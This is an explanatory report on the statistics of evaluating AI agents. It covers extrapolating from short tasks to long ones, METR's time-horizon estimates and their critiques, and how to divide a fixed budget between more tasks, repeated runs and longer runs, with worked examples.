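Long runs are expensive, so many evaluators test models on short instances and draw conclusions about longer tasks. They can draw three such conclusions from a short test, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Conclusion from a short test | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model will solve longer instances of the same task at a predictable rate | It uses the same method at every length, and its error rate stays constant or changes in a known way |
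| The model will do well on other tasks | Whatever makes the tested task hard also makes the other tasks hard |
| The model with the better score will also do better on long tasks | The gap is larger than chance, and the models' accuracy falls at similar rates as tasks get longer |

### Predicting longer instances of the same task

Suppose Model A solves 95 percent of a set of ten-step tasks. If its step accuracy is constant, it gets about 99.5 percent of steps right and should solve 58 percent of 100-step tasks. But Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy can fall during a run. Suppose Model A gets the first step right 99.5 percent of the time and loses 0.01 percentage points with each further step, so that it is still 98.5 percent accurate at step 100. The table compares the success rate predicted from constant accuracy with the actual rate, both for Model A and for Model B, which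 always gets 99.2 percent of steps right.

| Steps | Model A, predicted from ten steps | Model A, actual | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| 20 | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| 50 | 76% | 69% | 67% |
| 100 | 58% | 37% | 45% |
| 200 | 34% | 5% | 20% |

The evaluator expects Model A to succeed on one in three 200-step tasks, but it succeeds on one in twenty. Further testing at 20 steps would give little warning of this shortfall, because distinguishing a success rate of 89 percent from one of 90 percent takes several thousand runs.

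The prediction can also be too pessimistic, since agents can repair their mistakes. No curve fitted to short instances will be reliable if the model changes its method as the task grows. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on long additions.

### Rankings that change with length

An evaluator who tests the models only on tasks of up to 50 steps will conclude that Model A is better, but Model B is ahead at 100 steps and beyond.

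An evaluator who tested only single steps would probably see no difference between the models. Out of 500 one-step questions, Model A would get two or three wrong on average and Model B four, a gap that could easily be chance. This is a ceiling effect, in which every model scores so close to 100 percent that the test can't show which is better. The first step of Sinha and colleagues' adding task had the same effect.

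Rankings have also changed in real tests. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost its large lead over GPT-5.2 as the environments grew. In Apple's puzzles, reasoning models outperformed non-reasoning models only at medium sizes, so someone who tested only small puzzles might have concluded that reasoning used more tokens without improving results.

Very long instances also cannot rank models if all of them fail. Both kinds of model scored zero on Apple's largest puzzles, for example. A test separates models best at lengths where they succeed some of the time, and those lengths have to increase as models improve.

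### Fitting the puzzle to the model

Program-generated puzzles are convenient here because the evaluator can produce new ones at any size. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates its problems this way, with 44 tasks ranging from sorting and arithmetic to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. New instances prevent a model from reciting a memorised answer, though it can still have learned the general method, which the researchers regard as a legitimate skill.

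BeyondBench sets the problem size according to the model's output limit. It estimates the tokens needed for the prompt and the solution, adds 15 percent of the limit as a reserve for reasoning, and requires the total to stay within 85 percent of the limit. If the total is too high, it reduces the problem size by a fifth, rounds down and checks again.

For the Tower of Hanoi, Srivastava and colleagues allow 12 tokens per move. A 12-disk solution takes 49,140 tokens, which exceeds an output limit of 32,000, so their rule reduces the puzzle to nine disks, or 6,132 tokens. The rule skips ten disks, although that solution would also fit. In practice, they treat eight disks as a safe maximum for a 32,000-token limit and ten for 128,000, because reasoning also uses tokens.

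Testing each model only on puzzles whose solutions fit within its output limit avoids marking it wrong for answers it had no space to write, but can distort comparisons between models with different limits. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time is less than half as likely to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks as with eight. Of two equally accurate models, the one with the larger output limit could therefore score lower because it was given larger puzzles. Evaluators can prevent this by comparing models only at sizes that all of them attempted.

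### A short puzzle that most models failed

Even if a model's results on one puzzle are measured well at each length, they may not hold for another puzzle. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) uses the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves.

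To limit costs, Schepanowski and Ling used only 50 puzzles, ten from each of five groups sorted by the length of the shortest solution. Four models attempted them without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 percent when the prompt included worked examples of a search method. With only the rules in the prompt, it solved 8 percent, about the same as the smaller GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one puzzle, though it had reliably solved a River Crossing puzzle of 197 moves. Here too, the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

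Success on the 8-puzzle did not fall steadily as solutions got longer either, although all the models struggled with the longest ones. The uneven decline may be chance, since each group had only ten puzzles. If a model's true success rate were 40 percent in one group and 30 percent in the next, it would still score higher in the harder group about a quarter of the time.

Schepanowski and Ling limit their conclusion to models without tools such as code interpreters, which is sensible because a short search program solves every 8-puzzle. They also conclude that such models have substantial limitations in planning, but 50 instances of one puzzle can't alone support a conclusion about other tasks. The answer format also mattered. When the researchers listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time, no model, including GPT-5-Thinking, solved any of the puzzles.

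### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, which puts very different tasks on one scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

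Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects how capable the model is, and β measures how much harder a task gets for the model each time t doubles. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The table shows the resulting curve for a model with a two-hour horizon. The last column shows the curve if the model instead had the same chance of failing in every hour of human work, which is equivalent to a constant step accuracy.

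| Human time | Logistic curve | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The two curves differ by only six points for the shorter tasks but by a factor of about 35 at 16 hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on a set of mathematical programming problems, and the two kinds gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study describes the horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than universal properties of a model.

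The curve also determines the 80 percent horizon, which is 24 minutes for this model. METR warns in a January 2026 note that this figure is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and make the model appear worse on short ones.

A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to solve about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up. Its horizons therefore don't measure how many film reviews a model can classify in one response.

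### When the tasks are too short for the models

To estimate a model's 50 percent horizon well, METR needs both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails. By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and their human completion times were more often guesses. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

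Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, longer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, from March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of around 50 minutes. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, or 18 months at the new rate, which is close to the 20 months between the two publications.

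Human attempts at long tasks are expensive. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the NanoGPT speedrun, one 27-hour attempt costs $4,050, and four attempts at each of 20 such tasks cost $324,000. METR's update includes tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Errors in these estimates cause errors in the time horizon calculated from them.

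If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. The data do not show whether the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to METR's earlier results. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

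### Equal ratios of human time are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a spline, a curve that can bend wherever needed to fit the data. All the models share one spline, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI in general.

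The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both versions of their method predicted better on average than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction matters more for the early models on METR's chart than for recent ones.

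Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line fit. The chart may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its values in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

The flat stretch is a reason for caution about extrapolating to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues beyond the current range of about 30 hours. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 300 hours, a slightly better model could have a horizon ten times as long, but if difficulty rises steeply, even large improvements would barely lengthen the horizon.

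### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although the figure often comes from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much this matters.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long a task takes. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

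With an error of a factor of 2.3, a reported horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62 hours. If every human time is too low by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

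An error in the task times that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If the times for one-hour tasks are right but a typical professional would need 32 hours for the tasks listed at 16, an apparent rise from 1 to 16 hours would be five doublings instead of four. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then shrink to 2.9.

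### From METR's tasks to other work

A time horizon can be applied to other kinds of work only if the time humans take on a task predicts model success there too. When METR compared several fields in 2025, it excluded benchmarks where β was below 0.25 for most models, because it considered a time horizon meaningless in such cases. With β at 0.25, a model that solves half of its eight-hour tasks reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes, so task length is a poor predictor of whether the model will solve a task. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found only a weak relationship in video understanding, for example.

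METR's tasks also differ from ordinary jobs in ways unrelated to length. They come with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

The November update includes tasks with no clear way to check the results. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports, however, that Opus 5.5 is "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted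 them.

Epoch AI saw a similar gap when it gave six models its own office work, a test that Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

The writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He compares models' horizons at 80 percent success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He had no METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons on METR's scale from Epoch AI's index. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

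Horizons at 80 percent are also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the request leaves out necessary information. Suppose 15 percent of real tasks are like this. A model then has to solve 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. With β at 0.6, this makes its 80 percent horizon five times shorter, even though its ability hasn't changed. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

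The gap looks smaller near 50 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50 percent horizon of about three hours or slightly less, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The models and tasks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But an agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks will still often fail to finish a company's three-day assignments.

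### Holding back the longest tasks

An evaluator can test an extrapolation before relying on it by setting aside the longest tasks, fitting the curve to the others, and writing down how many of the longest tasks the curve predicts the model will solve. The evaluator then compares this prediction with the model's results on those tasks.

If the model with a two-hour horizon attempted 20 different 16-hour tasks, the logistic curve would predict about three successes, and a constant chance of failure would predict none. If the logistic curve is right, the model has about a 5 percent chance of failing all 20, so even this small set would be useful evidence.

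The cross-validation by Nguyen and Fithian does not show whether results on short tasks hold for long ones, because each of their five groups contained task families of various lengths. Their spline was therefore fitted to some long tasks whenever it predicted others. METR's new tasks would allow a proper test, in which a curve fitted to the 228 older tasks is used to predict results on the longer ones.

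When an evaluator tests an extrapolation on held-back tasks, those tasks should be longer than the fitted ones by at least the same factor as the planned extrapolation. Before extrapolating from two-hour tasks to 16-hour ones, for example, an evaluator can check whether results on tasks of up to 15 minutes predict results on two-hour tasks, which is also a factor of eight. Passing this test supports the extrapolation but doesn't guarantee that it will hold, because the trend can change at longer lengths. A curve fitted to METR's tasks of under two minutes would have predicted too many failures on 30-minute tasks, because difficulty stops rising between those lengths.

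The evaluator can use the same data to check whether the models rank in the same order on the shorter tasks as on the long ones. This works only if the shorter tasks are hard enough for the models to fail some of them.

Extrapolation is most defensible when the longer tasks are only slightly longer, are of the same kind, and the model already fails some of the time at the lengths tested. The token budget has to grow with task length, or runs that are cut off will look like a loss of ability. To predict performance on a different kind of work, the evaluator needs to test the model on at least a small sample of that work.

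## How to divide a fixed budget between harder tasks, more tasks and repeated runs

Testing on long tasks reduces the need to extrapolate, but the same budget covers fewer runs, so chance has more influence on the score. An evaluator can calculate how much precision is lost by using harder tasks, and whether more tasks or more repeated runs would restore it.

### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a model attempts n tasks once each and succeeds on a share p of them. The standard error of that score is

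SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. About 95 percent of the time, the two scores are within 1.96 standard errors of each other. The table shows what $10,000 buys when the model succeeds half the time.

| Price of a run | Runs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
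| $5 | 2,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |
| $50 | 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| $250 | 40 | 7.9 points | ±15.5 points |

If each run costs 50 times as much, a fixed budget buys one-fiftieth as many runs, which makes the sampling error about seven times as large (√50). With 40 runs per model, a model whose true score is ten points higher than another model's would fail to score higher about one time in five.

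The formula assumes that every run is on a different task and that the tasks are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled once he accounted for questions that shared a passage. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, so the formula may overstate that benchmark's precision too.

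### Differences between tasks and between runs

A score varies by chance for two reasons. Another set of tasks might have been easier or harder, and another run on the same task might have ended differently. If σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of one task, the variance of the score for n tasks run K times each is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / n.

The variance of a model's average score over n tasks, each run K times, is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK), where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task. The standard error is the square root of this. More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs per task reduce only the second. Miller gives the example of a test where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, so σ_b² = 1/12 and σ_w² = 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance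 by a third and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

An evaluator who counts repeats as new tasks will report a standard error that is too small. With Miller's values, the standard error for 40 tasks run five times each is 5.4 points, but treating the 200 runs as independent gives 3.5.

If the total number of runs is fixed, σ_w²/(nK) is fixed too, and only more tasks can lower the variance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that running 100 tasks four times each gives a 68 percent lower standard error than running ten tasks 40 times each. They assume that the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance between runs of the same task (σ_w²), a higher ratio than they found in practice. On GAIA, differences between tasks made up 77 percent of the variance for GPT-5 on the easiest level but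 only 30 percent for GPT-4o on the hardest. Even at 30 percent, the standard error would be 61 percent lower with 100 tasks.

In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested the same choice with real runs. They compared two ways for an agent to search the web before answering a question, and used about 34 million tokens on each of three designs.

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
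|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Asking more questions gave the most precise comparison. But when Ning and colleagues measured cost in dollars, they could not tell whether more questions were still better than repeated answers, because prompt caching makes repeated answers to the same material less expensive.

### How often to repeat each task

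New tasks also cost money to build and check. If building one costs a and running it once costs c, a budget B pays for n = B / (a + cK) tasks, and the variance becomes

(σ_b² + σ_w²/K) × (a + cK) / B.

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on K. One is σ_b²cK, which grows with K, and the other is σ_w²a/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

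K = √(σ_w² a / (σ_b² c)).

Suppose a task costs $800 to build and $100 to run, and Miller's variances apply. Then K = √(2 × 8) = 4. The table shows the results for a budget of $24,000.

| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 9.8 points |
| 2 | 24 | 8.3 points |
| 4 | 20 | 7.9 points |
| 8 | 15 | 8.3 points |
| 16 | 10 | 9.7 points |

Using half or twice the best number of repeats reduces precision only a little. This margin is useful because small pilot studies estimate the two variances poorly. On one set of 48 questions, Ning and colleagues attributed 70 percent of the variance to differences between questions when they ran two searches per question, but 32 percent when they ran five.

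If ten models will attempt the same tasks, c must include a run by each of them. At $1,000, the best K falls to 1.3. For an existing benchmark, a is zero, so the evaluator should run every available task once before repeating any. After that, the evaluator can repeat runs or vary the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that the best plan on a set of multiple-choice questions was to use every question first and then vary the wording.

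### Comparing two models

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. If both models attempt the same tasks, a hard set lowers both scores, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined many pairs of models and found that the variation between runs was then usually larger than the remaining variation between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator runs each problem once and ignores the fact that both models attempted the same problems. If the evaluator pairs the results by problem and runs each problem enough times, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

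In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations through SWE-bench Verified ten times each, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The best and worst scores of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median level of noise, an evaluator needs nine passes per agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement.

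*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $715 to $935 for one pass with each of three recent models. Nine passes for each of two agents would cost about $13,000 to $17,000. Even these runs would show only which agent is better on those 500 tasks, because the calculation that gave nine passes leaves out the differences between tasks.

An evaluator who only wants to check whether single runs are reliable can repeat a random part of the test. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had five recorded runs for each of 880 coding tasks and estimated the average score of all 4,400 runs from 1,100 of them. They used one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. If the pairs of runs rarely disagree, the missing runs probably would not change the score much. This sampling method gave narrower confidence intervals than picking 1,100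 runs at random in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 31 percent.

### Tasks that every model passes or fails

The standard error is smallest when a model passes or fails nearly everything, but such a test is a poor measure of ability. In the simplest model of test results, the chance of success p depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b.

An evaluator needs about 25 times as many runs on a task with a 1 percent success rate as on one with a 50 percent success rate to measure a model's ability, θ, equally well. Raising θ by one unit increases the success rate, p, from 50 to 73 percent on the easier task, but only from 1 to 2.7 percent on the harder one. A small increase in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times that increase, and the variance of a single run is also p(1 − p). The information in a run is the square of this rate of change divided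 by the variance, which is again p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at a 50 percent success rate, 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent, and 0.01 at 1 or 99 percent.

By this measure, 40 runs of long tasks at $250 each, with 50 percent success, provide 40 × 0.25 = 10 units of information. The 2,000 runs of short tasks at $5 each provide more information for the same money until the model passes 99.5 percent of them, so they are better value up to that point.

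In practice, the evaluator should switch to longer tasks much sooner. At a 99.5 percent success rate, the measurement depends on about ten failures, and a few faulty tasks could account for half of them. The calculation also assumes that the same ability determines success on short and long tasks, which an evaluator cannot take for granted.

Choosing very hard tasks does not remove the need for a large sample, even though nobody solves a famous open problem by luck. Wang argues that we should expect a model to fail on such a problem, and that we learn nothing from the failure. If models do solve some of the tasks, the usual rules about sample size apply.

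### Runs that end at a limit

The standard error does not account for errors that all push the score in the same direction. Suppose 18 of 40 runs succeed, 16 fail and 6 reach the token budget. Counting the cut-off runs as failures gives a score of 45 percent. If those runs had been given more tokens, the score could have been anywhere from 45 to 60 percent. Widening the margin of error around 45 percent would wrongly include lower scores. With 4,000 runs and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.8 points, but the range would still be 45 to 60 percent.

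Leaving out the cut-off runs gives 18 of 34, or 53 percent, but this is also biased, because runs that reach a limit tend to be on harder tasks. Statisticians call the results of cut-off runs censored, like those of patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs that reach a preset step limit as censored. It excludes runs that ended because the agent produced output the software could not read, since the agent's own behaviour ended them.

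Partial runs may contain no evidence about the outcome. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the deciding event always comes at the end, evaluators learn only from the runs they can afford to finish. If a full run costs $250, a hundred runs cut off at $100 could then provide less information than 40 complete ones, which cost the same. The practical solution is to continue a random sample of the cut-off runs under a higher limit and use those to estimate how the rest would have ended.

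### Partial credit for milestones

Published tests with large budgets often have few tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used 12 FrontierMath problems and at most 100 tasks from any other benchmark, with five runs per task in each condition. With Miller's variances, the standard error of a score is 3.4 points for 100 tasks and 9.9 points for 12. Unlimited repeats would lower the 9.9 only to 8.3. The estimated gain from a larger budget has a smaller standard error because both scores come from the same problems, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a single problem can affect their results.

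Their longest security test, The Last Ones, is a single task, so they cannot use it to estimate differences between tasks. They award partial credit for 32 milestones to get more information from each run. If only complete solutions counted, a model that always stopped after five milestones and one that always stopped after 25 would both score zero.

The 32 milestones lead towards one goal, however, and an agent that gets stuck on an early one may never attempt the later ones. Five runs with 32 milestones each therefore provide far less evidence than 160 independent tasks.

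The average number of milestones completed is also a poor guide to the chance of finishing. Suppose a model must complete 32 milestones in a fixed order and averages 16. If it has the same chance of passing each milestone it reaches, that chance is about 95 percent and it finishes 22 percent of its runs. A model that always gets stuck on the 17th milestone has the same average but never finishes. Evaluators should therefore publish where each run stopped as well as the average.

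### Testing on part of a benchmark

An evaluator can save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved, since these are the most informative. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks on seven benchmarks. Agents ranked in nearly the same order on the remaining tasks as on the full benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.94 and was 0.87 at worst, compared with 0.54 at worst for random subsets of the same size.

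Ndzomga estimates a saving of about $450 per agent across six of these benchmarks. He assumes that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks, but medium tasks may well cost more than the easy ones the method removes.

The method has clear limits:

- It preserves rankings better than scores. Predictions of an agent's full score became much less accurate when the agent used a new scaffold.
- It needs enough medium tasks. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, has only four among 65, and the rank correlation there was 0.74.
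- Five to ten agents have to attempt the full benchmark first, and a large jump in ability can make the selection out of date.

Keeping only the hardest tasks worked worst, with a correlation of 0.64, because nearly every agent failed them. A developer who shortens a test by dropping the easier half of its tasks may lose most of the test's value for ranking current models.

Small benchmarks are also harder to shrink. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that preserving the ranking took 50 of 295 tasks on one benchmark but 52 of 63 on its successor.

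A single accurate result from a subset of tasks can be misleading. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that using 60 of 296 bug-fixing tasks reproduced one model's score to within 0.8 points and cut the cost from $114 to $20. At a 50 percent success rate, a random sample of 60 tasks would have a standard error of almost 6 points, but it would still come within 0.8 points about one time in nine.

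### Adjusting for the difficulty of each task

Item response models, which psychologists developed for human exams, use the formula with θ and b above. The evaluator estimates each task's difficulty from earlier models' results, then estimates a new model's ability from a small number of tasks. Researchers applied this method to language models before agents became common. For example, tinyBenchmarks (2024) estimates scores on large question sets from a few well-chosen questions.

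Adjusting for difficulty matters when models attempt different tasks. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) studies tests in which the next model to run is chosen during the evaluation. It warns that if the hard tasks come first, a model whose evaluation stops early looks worse than it is. An item response model can correct for this if its difficulty estimates are right.

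Estimating ability from a few tasks will often be unreliable for agents. Wang argues that when results vary a lot between runs, a few tasks cannot give a reliable signal, and one run per model is not enough to judge a task. A single ability scale is also too simple for models that improve overall but get worse on some tasks, as newer models did in UK AISI's tests. The approach is most useful when earlier models have run each task many times, which is rarely affordable for long tasks.

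### Stopping runs early

Testing on a subset of tasks doesn't make each run cheaper. Shi and colleagues try to shorten runs by predicting how each will end and stopping it once confidence in the prediction is high enough. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps on further testing. They trained small statistical models on more than 21,000 runs by earlier agents to make these predictions from signs such as repeated edits, error messages and the time since the last test.

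On SWE-bench Verified, stopping runs early saved 26 percent of steps and 33 percent of input tokens. The token saving was larger because late turns have the longest transcripts. The agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average. Stopping more readily saved 63 percent of steps but changed scores by an average of 4.1 points.

For agents with an unfamiliar scaffold on TerminalBench, predictions of failure were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for predictions of success. An evaluator can therefore stop the runs that are predicted to fail and let the others finish.

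This makes the remaining error one-sided, because a wrongly stopped run can only lower the score. The best agents lose the most. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, the average agent lost 0.9 points, while the top three lost 1.2 to 2.2. The top agents have more successes to lose, and they may also recover from situations where earlier agents always failed. A test for detecting new abilities should therefore not rely on older agents' results to decide which runs are hopeless. At the least, the evaluator should let a random share of the flagged runs continue and count how many succeed.

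### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

Running every task on a small budget and predicting the score at a large one would be cheaper still, but the predictions may be unreliable. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests this approach on research agents, which try to improve a result over many hours. Given the first 5 to 20 percent of a run, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 predicted the rest better than a rule that repeats the latest value. Progress came in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches, and the models predicted gains that did not occur.

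Seeing several runs of the same task together helped the models judge which tasks had the most room for improvement, and their judgements got better as the number of runs rose from two to eight. Cheap runs can therefore help an evaluator decide where to spend the rest of the budget, even if they cannot replace expensive runs.

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses small samples to predict pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts.

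The difficulty comes from tasks that the model has not yet solved. If it solves a task once in 100 attempts on average, there is a 90 percent chance that the first ten will all fail, and the results will then look the same as those for an impossible task. A run of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The formula also covers only further attempts of the same length, so it cannot be used to predict what a longer run would achieve.

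### A design for one test

Suppose an evaluator has $32,000 to measure how well an agent handles long software tasks and wants to reuse the tasks for later models.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pilot with ten published tasks at each of three lengths, run once | $2,000 |
| 60 new tasks at $300 each | $18,000 |
| Three runs per task, at an average of $50 | $9,000 |
| Continuing 12 cut-off runs, for up to $250 each | $3,000 |

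In the pilot, the agent solves nine of the ten short tasks, five of the medium ones and one of the long ones. The evaluator chooses the medium length. Five out of ten is a rough estimate, but the true rate is probably between 24 and 76 percent, and anywhere in that range each run provides at least 70 percent of the maximum information. The evaluator selects a length rather than individual tasks because keeping only tasks with particular results would distort the score.

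To choose the number of repeats, K, the evaluator assumes the two variances are equal. Bjarnason and colleagues' results imply roughly this for one of their agents, which solved 34 percent of 500 tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The best K is then √(300/50) = 2.4. Two and three runs per task are equally good, but three show more clearly how consistent the agent is. The standard error for 60 tasks is 5.3 points.

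Each run has a limit of $100. Token use varies widely between runs, so the evaluator expects some to reach the limit and saves their state so that they can be continued. Of the 180 runs, 81 succeed and 36 are cut off, so the score at $100 is 45 percent. The evaluator then raises the limit to $350 for 12 of the 36, chosen at random, and four of them succeed. If a third of all 36 would have succeeded, the score at $350 is about 52 percent, with a standard error of 5.7 points. The evaluator reports both scores with their limits.

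Testing a later model costs at most $12,000 because it needs no new tasks. If mostly the same tasks are hard for both models, with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their scores at the $100 limit has a standard error of 4.7 points. The test would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13-point improvement. Even with unlimited runs per task, the smallest improvement it could detect with that probability would be 8 points. Detecting a five-point improvement with three runs per task would take about 420 tasks.
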